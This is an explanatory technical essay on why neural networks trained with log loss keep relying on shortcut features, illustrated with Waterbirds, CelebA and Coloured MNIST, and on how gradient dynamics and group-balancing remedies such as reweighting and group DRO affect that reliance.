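# Why models trained with log loss keep relying on shortcuts

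## What a shortcut is and how log loss trains a model

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which gave the problem its name, gives the example of a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan. Because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, the classifier could guess reasonably well just by identifying the hospital.

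In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds that reproduces the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against forest. The remaining 5% of each kind have the opposite background. These make up about 240 of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land.

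The background in these pictures is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably under other conditions. The bird is the core feature, which has the same relation to the label across conditions. A gull over the sea is an aligned example because the shortcut predicts the correct label, while a gull in a bamboo forest is a conflicting example because the shortcut predicts the wrong one. The correlation strength, r, is the share of training examples that are aligned, and it is 0.95 in Waterbirds.

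Average accuracy hides reliance on a shortcut almost completely. A classifier that went by background alone would score 95% on new pictures with the same mix, while getting every conflicting picture wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy. They sort the test pictures by label and shortcut value, which gives four groups in Waterbirds, measure accuracy in each and keep the lowest figure. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in the usual way, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Guessing by coin flip would give 50%. (Their test set pairs each kind of bird equally often with land and water, so that the rare combinations are numerous enough to measure. The average then weights the groups as in the training set.)

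Papers on shortcuts use different terms for the same ideas. A shortcut is also called a spurious feature or a bias, and a core feature is also called a stable, signal or invariant feature. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls a sample bias-aligned if a rule based on the shortcut would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if it would not. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction but uses the names shortcut group and leftover group. Other papers call them majority and minority groups. Older work on shortcut learning uses the terms "dataset bias" or "the Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

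### How log loss weighs each example

Nothing in the standard training procedure distinguishes a bird from a background. The procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): out of all possible settings of the model's parameters θ, choose the one with the lowest average loss on the n training examples,

minimise over θ: (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)],

where x is a picture, y its label and ℓ a measure of how wrong the model is on that example. For classification the usual choice of ℓ is log loss, also known as cross-entropy or logistic loss. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

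With two classes the formula becomes very simple. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let the model output a score f(x) that is positive when it favours the first class and negative when it favours the second. The margin is the score times the true label, m = y·f(x), so a large positive margin means confidently right and a large negative one confidently wrong. The probability of the correct label is p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the log loss is

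−log p = log(1 + exp(−m)).

Confidence is the probability the model gives to the label it predicts. Unlike the margin, it doesn't depend on whether that label is right, so margins of 4.6 and −4.6 both correspond to 99% confidence.

Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent: compute how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, then move all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it. By the chain rule, one example's contribution to that calculation has two factors, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin and the slope of the margin with respect to the parameters. The first factor is

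dℓ/dm = −exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)) = −1/(1 + exp(m)).

The minus sign means that each step pushes towards a larger margin. The absolute value, 1/(1 + exp(m)), is the example's gradient weight. It equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

| Model's answer on one example | Probability of correct label | Margin | Log loss | Gradient weight |
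|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 99.9% confident | 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Right, 99% confident | 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 99% confident | 0.01 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

Other things being equal, one confident mistake contributes as much to the parameter update as 99 confident correct answers. This matters for shortcuts because a model that relies on the background will make its confident mistakes on conflicting examples. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses these mistakes to explain why training with large steps can reduce reliance on a shortcut.

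The gradient weight cannot exceed 1. When a model goes from 99% to 99.9% confidence in a wrong answer, its loss on that example rises from 4.6 to 6.9, but the weight only rises from 0.99 to 0.999. As the margin m grows, the weight shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, because exp(m) is finite for any finite m. The loss never reaches zero either, so "zero loss" here means that training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing the margins. Once the model fits its examples so confidently that their gradient weights are close to zero, training is saturated, and the parameters barely change.

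Nam and colleagues also use a different loss, the generalised cross-entropy (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the log-loss gradient multiplied by p^q, which shrinks the contribution of examples the model gets wrong. At q = 1, a wrong answer and a right answer, both given with 99% confidence, each get a weight of 0.0099, so the mistake no longer counts for more. Nam and colleagues used this loss to train a network to rely on the shortcut, so that they could find the conflicting examples.

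The gradient weight sets the size of an example's update, and the features present in the example determine its direction. A minimal model of Waterbirds has the score f = a·s + b·c, where s is +1 or −1 according to which class the background suggests, and c is +1 or −1 according to which class the bird suggests. Every training example raises b, the weight on the core feature. Aligned examples also raise a, the weight on the shortcut, by the same amount, while conflicting examples lower it.

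With just these two parameters, the model can get the conflicting examples right only by making b larger than a. A real network has millions of parameters, so it can instead memorise those examples. To memorise an example is to fit it using details peculiar to it, such as the exact outline of one branch, which don't help with new examples. Memorisation also raises the margin and shrinks the gradient weight, and the loss for a given margin is the same however the network reaches it.

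### Two situations that need different explanations

Two datasets are called Coloured MNIST, and the difference between them is important for understanding shortcuts. Both colour the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that colour correlates with the label.

In the version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels are then flipped. Reading every digit perfectly therefore gives an expected accuracy of only 75%. Colour agrees with the final label more often, in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other. At test time the relation reverses, and colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, whereas one that received only greyscale images scored about 73% on both. Because the core feature,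 digit shape, is imperfect and the colour shortcut adds real information about the training labels, a model that minimises average training loss ought to use colour, which explains the failure at test time.

Nam and colleagues use a version with ten classes and no flipped labels. The label is the digit, and each digit has a colour that goes with it in most training images, but colour adds no information once the digit is known. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) notes that, in this kind of dataset, recognising the digit is the only rule that classifies both the aligned and the conflicting images correctly. Yet with r at 0.99, the network scored only 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated. It scored 96.4% when trained on images without the colour correlation, so it was able to learn the digits. Accuracy fell as r rose, from 77.6% at r = 0.95 to 35.3% at r =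 0.995.

Puli and colleagues formalize this second situation. If the core feature determines the label, the shortcut adds no information about the label once the core feature is known. The best possible predictor for the training distribution uses the core feature alone, and it remains the best predictor when the relation between shortcut and label changes. ERM targets that predictor, at least given unlimited data. Better predictions therefore can't explain why the model relies on the shortcut.

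The limiting case r = 1 is a separate problem, because no training example conflicts with the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape. But the training data gave no reason to prefer shape to position, and only the experimenters' intentions made shape the right rule. When r is below 1, the data do give a reason, because the shortcut alone gets some examples wrong.

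The model does eventually fit the training examples that conflict with the shortcut, but it can still do poorly on similar examples at test. The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds test pictures had scored 100% on the worst group in training, so it had classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found the same pattern in its own ERM models and attributed it to overfitting. Those models often had perfect training accuracy on minority groups but consistently poor test accuracy on them. By the end of such a run, the model classifies every training example correctly, whether it fits the shortcut or conflicts with it, so the loss does little to change the model further.

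In the second situation, the core feature could bring the loss to zero on its own, and every training example pushes the network towards it. Networks often learn the shortcut first, but why do they keep relying on it?

### The datasets that recur

Waterbirds is close to the second situation but not quite an instance of it. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports finding mislabeled landbirds and pictures with several birds in the dataset. With these corrected, ERM reached 80.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The training settings also differed, so cleaner data may not explain the whole gain.

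In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to classify a person's hair as blond or dark, and gender is the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but only 41.1% on its worst group.

CivilComments is a dataset of 450,000 online comments to classify as toxic or not. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks that test models on data that differs from their training data, combines eight identities with the two labels to form sixteen groups, and scores a model by its performance on the worst group. Crowdworkers judged which comments were toxic, so it is less plausible here than it is for birds that the core feature determines the label.

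Coloured MNIST is the one dataset where the experimenter decides, by flipping labels or leaving them alone, whether colour adds useful information beyond the digit's shape. Success on the flipped version shows that a remedy can make a model stop using useful information, which is different from making it stop using a feature it never needed.

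## How a shortcut gets ahead and what the gradients then look like

Neural networks tend to learn a shortcut before the core feature because early training favours whichever feature changes the output most, and a small share of examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label hardly slows this learning. A linear model with two inputs shows this in a single training step. The core input is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The shortcut input is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label's in a fraction r = 0.9 of the examples. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at zero.

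At the start every margin is zero, so every example has a gradient weight of 0.5. The gradient pushes the core weight up at a rate of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Aligned examples push the shortcut weight up and conflicting examples push it down, for a net rate of 0.5 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 4. The shortcut weight therefore grows eight times as fast as the core weight. The shortcut feature is also ten times as large as the core feature, so its contribution to the margin on an aligned example grows 80 times as fast. After one step of size 0.01, the shortcut contributes 0.4 and the core feature 0.005.

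In general, if the shortcut input is k times the size of the core input, its contribution to the score initially grows (2r − 1)k² times as fast. The k is squared because an input's size affects both the gradient and the weight's effect on the score. The conflicting examples only multiply the shortcut's speed by 2r − 1, which is 0.8 here, so the core input's contribution would grow faster at first if the two inputs were the same size.

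### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats these two influences separately. Predictivity is the probability that a feature, taken alone, gives the correct label. Availability covers whatever makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. A feature can be more available because it is larger, appears in many places in the input, or takes less computation to extract.

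Hermann and colleagues ran their main experiments on synthetic data built from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor and spread it along a random direction of a 100-dimensional input. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut had the same predictivity or less. Because neither feature is perfectly predictive, even the best possible classifier may rely partly on the shortcut, so they defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's reliance on it.

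When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias toward the shortcut was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units, and a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Linear networks stayed fairly close to the best classifier.

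The theoretical part of the paper gives a formula for the trade-off in a very wide two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and distance between the class averages. That distance increases with predictivity, so higher amplification can make up for lower predictivity. The derivation uses a quadratic approximation of the kernel and assumes that the data vary little within each class, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

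Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in images. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour the core feature. Enlarging the circle made the network rely on it more. They also used pictures sampled from Waterbirds, with the bird's predictivity held at 0.99. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted fell much faster than it would for the best classifier. Shrinking the visible background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those pictures. These changes did not alter the bird's relation to the label, so they are good evidence that availability matters separately from predictivity.

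### Simplicity bias

A feature's availability depends on the complexity of the rule it requires as well as on its size. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, but the classifier needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the axis.

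One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 input coordinates (before a random rotation). A single straight cut on the first coordinate separated the classes, and each of the other 49 had the five-band pattern. Every coordinate alone predicted the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which breaks its relation to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network to chance, while shuffling all the complex coordinates at once had no effect on how well it separated the classes. But when they removed the simple coordinate and trained again, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the complex ones, so those were not too hard to learn.

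Another version of the test used images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image-recognition networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In both experiments r was effectively 1, as in the task with stars and moons, so no training example penalised the networks for ignoring everything but the simple feature. Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a one-hidden-layer network, but the proof uses hinge loss, which becomes zero once an example's margin reaches 1. Training therefore stops once the simple feature fits the data well enough. Log loss never reaches zero, so the proof doesn't show what happens when training continues under log loss with some conflicting examples.

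The definition is also limited, because counting pieces works for coordinates that an experimenter has designed but is hard to apply to a forest or a beak. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature and so relied on partly artificial datasets such as coloured digits. Murali, Puli and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, avoid the problem by measuring difficulty during training with prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers a network needs before its answer on an example settles. In their medical and everyday images, a spurious feature that correlated with the label became a shortcut only if it was also easier than the core feature. The network then picked it up early in training and in its early layers.

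### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Availability and simplicity both describe what a network learns quickly. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive this speed from the network's gradients. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the output's gradients at x and x′, taken with respect to the parameters. If K(x, x′) is large, raising the output at x also raises the output at x′.

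An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that keeps its shape when the kernel acts on it. The kernel only multiplies it by a number, the eigenvalue. This gives a simple description of training if the network is infinitely wide, so that the kernel stays constant, and if the loss is squared error. The remaining error along eigenfunction i after time t is then

exp(−ηλᵢt) × (initial error along eigenfunction i),

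where η is the learning rate and λᵢ the eigenvalue. The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

In the linear task at the start of this section, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, and its eigenvalues are about 100.6 and 0.36. The first eigenfunction is almost entirely the shortcut, and the second contains most of what the core feature adds. Training with squared error would remove the error along the first about 280 times as fast as the error along the second.

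Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. They show that directions pointing towards clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster averages have similar lengths. Here the shortcut is learned first because so many examples contain it, rather than because its input is larger. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a related result, also with squared error, in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They find that networks first learn the features that explain more of the variance.

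The leading eigenfunctions seem to match shortcuts in nonlinear networks. Lim and colleagues found that in a small convolutional network, these eigenfunctions responded mostly to the background in Waterbirds and to a small patch in the corner of handwritten digits. In a pretrained ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut lined up with the leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did, for both Waterbirds and CelebA. The ResNet-18 comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's test predictions. In a more controlled test, they varied the patch on the digits from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, and larger patches lined up better with the leading eigenfunctions.

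An eigenvalue gives the speed of learning, which doesn't determine what the finished model relies on. Lim and colleagues do show that a linear network trained with squared error can still weight the shortcut more heavily after convergence, but the effect depends on how widely the data spread within each cluster and disappears when the spread is tiny. They also acknowledge that longer cluster mean vectors raise the eigenvalue while lowering the final contribution. In the linear networks of Hermann and colleagues, too, a more available feature ended up with little excess influence. To find out whether a head start lasts under log loss, we need to look at the gradients after the network has learned the shortcut.

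### The gradients after the network has learned the shortcut

Two numbers are enough to describe this stage. Suppose the core feature adds an amount c to the margin of every example, and the shortcut adds a to the margin of aligned examples and subtracts a from the margin of conflicting ones. (Here a and c are contributions to the margin, so c no longer stands for the value of the core feature.) Aligned examples have the margin c + a and conflicting examples c − a, and the average log loss is

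L = r log(1 + exp(−(c + a))) + (1 − r) log(1 + exp(−(c − a))).

Gradient descent changes a at the rate

r/(1 + exp(c + a)) − (1 − r)/(1 + exp(c − a)),

and it changes c at the rate given by the same two terms added together. Call these rates the pulls on the shortcut and on the core feature. Each term is a group's share of the data multiplied by its gradient weight.

If the shortcut gets far enough ahead, c is still about zero while a settles. The pull on the shortcut is then zero when exp(a) = r/(1 − r), or

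a = log(r/(1 − r)).

For r = 0.95 this is 2.94. The model then assigns 95% probability to the class the shortcut indicates, which equals how often the shortcut is right. Aligned examples have a gradient weight of 0.05, and conflicting examples have a weight of 0.95. The aligned group pulls the shortcut up with a strength of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the conflicting group pulls it down with the same strength, 0.05 × 0.95.

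For the core feature the two contributions add up to 0.095. Before any learning, the pull on it was 0.5. The shortcut has reduced it by the factor

2r(1 − r)/0.5 = 4r(1 − r) = 0.19.

The core feature now grows at about a fifth of its initial speed. Half of its remaining gradient comes from the conflicting examples, which make up only 5% of the data.

As c grows, the gradient weights change, and so does the balance point for a. The table shows the balance for r = 0.95, assuming the shortcut adjusts quickly while the core feature grows slowly. The last two columns compare the pull on the core feature with the pull at the same c if the model did not use the shortcut.

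| Core contribution c | Shortcut contribution a | Margin on conflicting examples | Pull on core feature | Pull if a were 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | −2.94 | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 | 0.076 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 3.51 | 0.0029 | 0.0067 | 0.43 |

The model classifies the conflicting examples correctly once c exceeds a, at c = 1.81. With small steps, reaching that point takes about 3.5 times as long as reaching the same c without a shortcut. The gradient on the core feature falls throughout, mostly because log loss gives smaller gradients on examples that the model fits well, with or without a shortcut. As a fraction of the gradient without a shortcut, it rises from 0.19 towards 0.44, so the slowdown eases.

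The shortcut contribution doesn't go to zero. When c is very large, the gradient weights are close to exp(−(c + a)) and exp(−(c − a)), and the two groups balance when exp(2a) = r/(1 − r). This gives

a = ½ log(r/(1 − r)) = 1.47,

half of the value at c = 0. The core feature keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs the shortcut by any margin one likes, and the model classifies both groups correctly. It is still somewhat less confident on conflicting examples. In this model, then, log loss slows the learning of the core feature without stopping it, and the shortcut remains in the score without causing errors.

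### Experiments with unlimited data

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, prove the factor 4r(1 − r) for a two-layer network, under assumptions that include a division of the network into two parts. One part has learned the shortcut and gives the best prediction possible from the shortcut alone, which is the value log(r/(1 − r)) above. The other part still outputs approximately zero, and its gradient on the core feature is 4r(1 − r) times what it would be if shortcut and label were unrelated. They observed such a division in their trained networks, where some neurons had large weights on the shortcut's inputs and others on the core feature's inputs, but they say that proving that it occurs would be difficult.

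They tested the account on strings of +1s and −1s. In a typical run, the core feature was the product of ten entries in the string, the shortcut was the product of four others, and the two agreed in 90% of the examples. Such products, called parities, become much harder to learn as the number of entries grows. According to the theory, the shortcut's gradient advantage at the start of training grows exponentially with the difference in the number of entries, while its imperfect correlation only multiplies that advantage by 2r − 1, as in the linear task.

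In the main experiments, the network received fresh examples throughout training, so it couldn't lower its loss by memorising a fixed set. It still learned the core feature, even with r at 0.99, but took longer when the shortcut was simpler or r was higher. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. Learning time changed little until r reached about 0.8 and then rose steeply, which roughly fits the formula, since 4r(1 − r) is 0.64 at r = 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99.

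Whether the shortcut persisted depended on r. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the network's last hidden layer still contained the shortcut by fitting a new output layer to predict its value. At high r, the shortcut was still easy to predict from that layer after long training, and the network's weights on it stayed large, even with a penalty on large weights. At r around 0.6, the shortcut faded as the network learned the core feature. In the two-number model, the shortcut contribution that remains at large c is also larger for higher r, at 1.10 for r = 0.9 and 0.20 for r = 0.6.

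(Qiu and colleagues write that the best shortcut contribution tends to zero as c grows without limit. Minimising the loss formula in their paper for a given large c gives half of log(r/(1 − r)) instead, and this agrees better with their finding that the shortcut persists.)

They also found that the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time when both were staircase functions, which build a complex feature out of simpler ones so that learning the easy parts helps with the harder parts. The two-number model with c = 0 describes the parities well but is too simple for the staircases, which Qiu and colleagues argue are closer to real data.

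### What lasting reliance requires

Models trained to completion on Waterbirds still fail on test pictures where the bird and background conflict, so the shortcut must do more than delay learning of the core feature.

Memorisation is one possible explanation. In the two-number model, suppose the network memorises the conflicting training examples when c = 0 and a = 2.94, so that their gradient weights fall to zero. The pull on the core feature halves, from 0.095 to 0.0475, while the pull on the shortcut rises from zero to 0.0475 because the conflicting examples no longer oppose it. From then on, a and c grow by equal amounts, so the margin on a new conflicting example, c − a, stays at −2.94. The model therefore gets every new conflicting example wrong, even though it gets every training example right.

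Shah and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they made the simple feature right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was right every time. Their six networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. On the training data, they scored between 98.4% and 99.9%. The simple feature can't account for more than about 95%, so the networks must have fitted most of the other examples without learning any of the complex features. The researchers had searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for the best validation accuracy, so poor settings are an unlikely explanation. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they replaced the unlimited supply of parity examples with a fixed set of 20,000, and many runs ended with the core feature poorly learned.

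The network may also have trouble representing the core feature. The two-number model assumes that a pull on c makes c grow, but a real network must first build a bird detector from pixels. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 starting from random weights didn't learn the core feature at all. Networks pretrained on a large image collection did much better and were less sensitive to the shortcut, presumably because they already had features useful for recognising birds. Conversely, when Li and colleagues made coloured digits harder to read by adding random noise, the network relied more on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label.

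The core feature is harder to learn when the correlation strength is close to 1. At r = 0.999 the slowdown factor is 0.004, so the model starts learning the core feature at 1/250 of the normal speed. At that correlation, a dataset the size of Waterbirds would contain only about five conflicting pictures, which a network could easily memorise.

Finally, training may end too soon. For r = 0.95, the two-number model gets every conflicting example wrong until c reaches 1.81, so it still follows the shortcut if training stops before then. Li and colleagues observed the same order on a two-class version of Coloured MNIST, where the network's early predictions depended mostly on colour and its later ones mostly on the digit. Longer training can therefore help, but on a small dataset it also gives the network more time to memorise the conflicting examples.

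## The view that the training data reward the shortcut

The simplest explanation is that a model keeps relying on a shortcut because the shortcut improves its predictions on the training data. ERM minimizes average loss on those data, so the best model by that measure uses any cue that lowers the loss. On this view, the training procedure is working correctly, and the remedy is to change the data or the weight given to each example.

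### An imperfect core feature

The explanation is correct when the core feature sometimes points to the wrong label. Suppose two classes are equally common, the core feature indicates the right one 90% of the time, and the shortcut does so 95% of the time. If the two cues make their mistakes independently within each class, Bayes' rule lets us add their evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. The core feature adds log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in favour of the class it indicates, and the shortcut adds log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

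When the cues agree, their log-odds add up to 5.14, a probability of 99.4%. When they disagree, the shortcut's class leads by 0.75, a probability of 68%. The best predictor therefore always predicts the shortcut's class, and the core feature only changes the probability it assigns. Using both cues gives an average log loss of 0.119, compared with 0.325 for the core feature alone. If the shortcut is right only half the time at test, this predictor's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while the core feature alone would still give 90%.

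A shortcut can matter even when it is less reliable than the core feature. Two independent shortcuts that are each right 80% of the time each add 1.39 to the log-odds, together enough to outweigh the core feature. If the core feature is right 97% of the time, it adds 3.48 and outweighs the 95% shortcut, but the model is only 63% confident when they disagree. As the core feature's accuracy approaches 100%, its log-odds grow without limit and the shortcut stops mattering.

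*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) proves that ordinary training makes the same switch. The model is a weighted sum of two inputs, each +1 or −1, trained with log loss and a penalty on the squared weights. Li measures each input by its correlation with the label, which is twice its accuracy minus one, so the cues above have correlations of 0.8 and 0.9. The trained classifier follows either the shortcut or the core feature on every example, whichever has the higher average correlation in training. The strength of the penalty does not affect where the switch occurs.

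The version of Coloured MNIST with flipped labels fits this condition. In training, the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and the colour 85% on average, so a classifier should rely on colour and score 85% in training and 10% at test. The network trained by ERM scored close to this, with 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test.

Whether this reliance does harm depends on the test data. In one of Li's simulations, the core feature was right 77.5% of the time in training and the shortcut 90%. On test data where the shortcut is right 35% of the time, a classifier that follows it has an error rate of 65%, compared with 22.5% for the core feature. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the classifier's error rate falls to 15%, lower than the core feature's. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off which implies that using a spurious correlation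 can improve performance on data like the training data.

### Too few contradictions

When the core feature is perfect, however, Li shows that the shortcut still receives a positive weight, but a smaller one than the core feature, so the classifier makes no errors whatever the shortcut's value at test. As with the two-number model, the best predictor can't explain the errors on Waterbirds, at least if we treat the bird as a perfect feature.

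Defenders of this view add that too few examples contradict the shortcut. In Waterbirds, a model that classifies birds by background has only about 240 exceptions to memorise.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) calculates the best weights for a linear classifier with two noisy numerical inputs, the shortcut and the core feature, whose average sizes are μₛ and μ꜀. The best weights are proportional to (μₛ, μ꜀) if the classifier is trained only on aligned examples, and to (−μₛ, μ꜀) if it is trained only on conflicting ones, so only the sign of the shortcut's weight differs. In an equal mixture, the opposite effects on the shortcut's weight cancel, and its best value is zero. In a 95:5 mixture, the aligned examples mostly determine it.

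### Balancing the groups

If the mixture is the problem, one remedy is to equalise it. Three standard methods do this when the shortcut's value is known for every training example.

Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. In Waterbirds this leaves 56 pictures of each combination of bird and background, or 224 in total. The background then no longer predicts the type of bird, and r is 0.5.

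Reweighting keeps all the examples but divides each one's loss by its group's share of the data. With 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land, each of those waterbirds counts about 62 times as much as each of those landbirds. Researchers often draw examples from each group with equal probability instead, which has the same effect on average. In the two-number model, reweighting gives each group a share of one half, so the initial pull on the shortcut is zero and the model learns the core feature at the normal speed.

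Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed alongside Waterbirds, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example from a random group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), rescales all the weights to sum to one, and then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. With η = 0.1, a loss of 4.6 multiplies the weight by 1.58, while a loss of 0.01 hardly changes it. Groups with high loss therefore gain weight until the network improves on them.

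Unlike reweighting, group DRO adjusts its weights in response to the network's progress. This matters on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the shortcut, because they often appear in contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with ERM, 64.8% with reweighting and 77.7% with group DRO. Reweighting had put too much emphasis on the rarest group, which hurt performance on the others.

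In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the three remedies, tuning each equally. They tried 50 random settings of each method on each dataset and picked the best by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The last column of the table gives the average drop in accuracy when they considered only weakly regularised models, meaning those with a small penalty on the weights and no early stopping.

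| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Loss with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 9.4 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 12.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 10.3 |

Simple balancing roughly matches group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the negation shortcut in MultiNLI is too mild to need a measure as strong as balancing. By their counts, negation words appear in only about 7% of the pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and balancing removes useful data.

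Subsampling does well in this comparison despite discarding over 95% of Waterbirds and CelebA. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) try to avoid discarding so much data. They first train on a balanced subset, so that the network learns the core feature, and then add the remaining data in small random portions. They report worst-group accuracy 2.8% above the best previous method on average, with training up to ten times as fast.

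### Why reweighting can wear off

The benefit of reweighting may disappear as training continues. When the margin m is large, log loss is close to exp(−m). Multiplying it by a weight k gives

k × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log k)),

so a weight of 62 has the same effect as demanding an extra margin of log 62 = 4.1. That is a big demand when margins are around 5. But a network that can fit every training example can keep increasing its margins indefinitely, and an extra 4.1 makes little difference when they are in the hundreds.

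Byrd and Lipton (2018) observed this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, where they trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, about the same as the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point.

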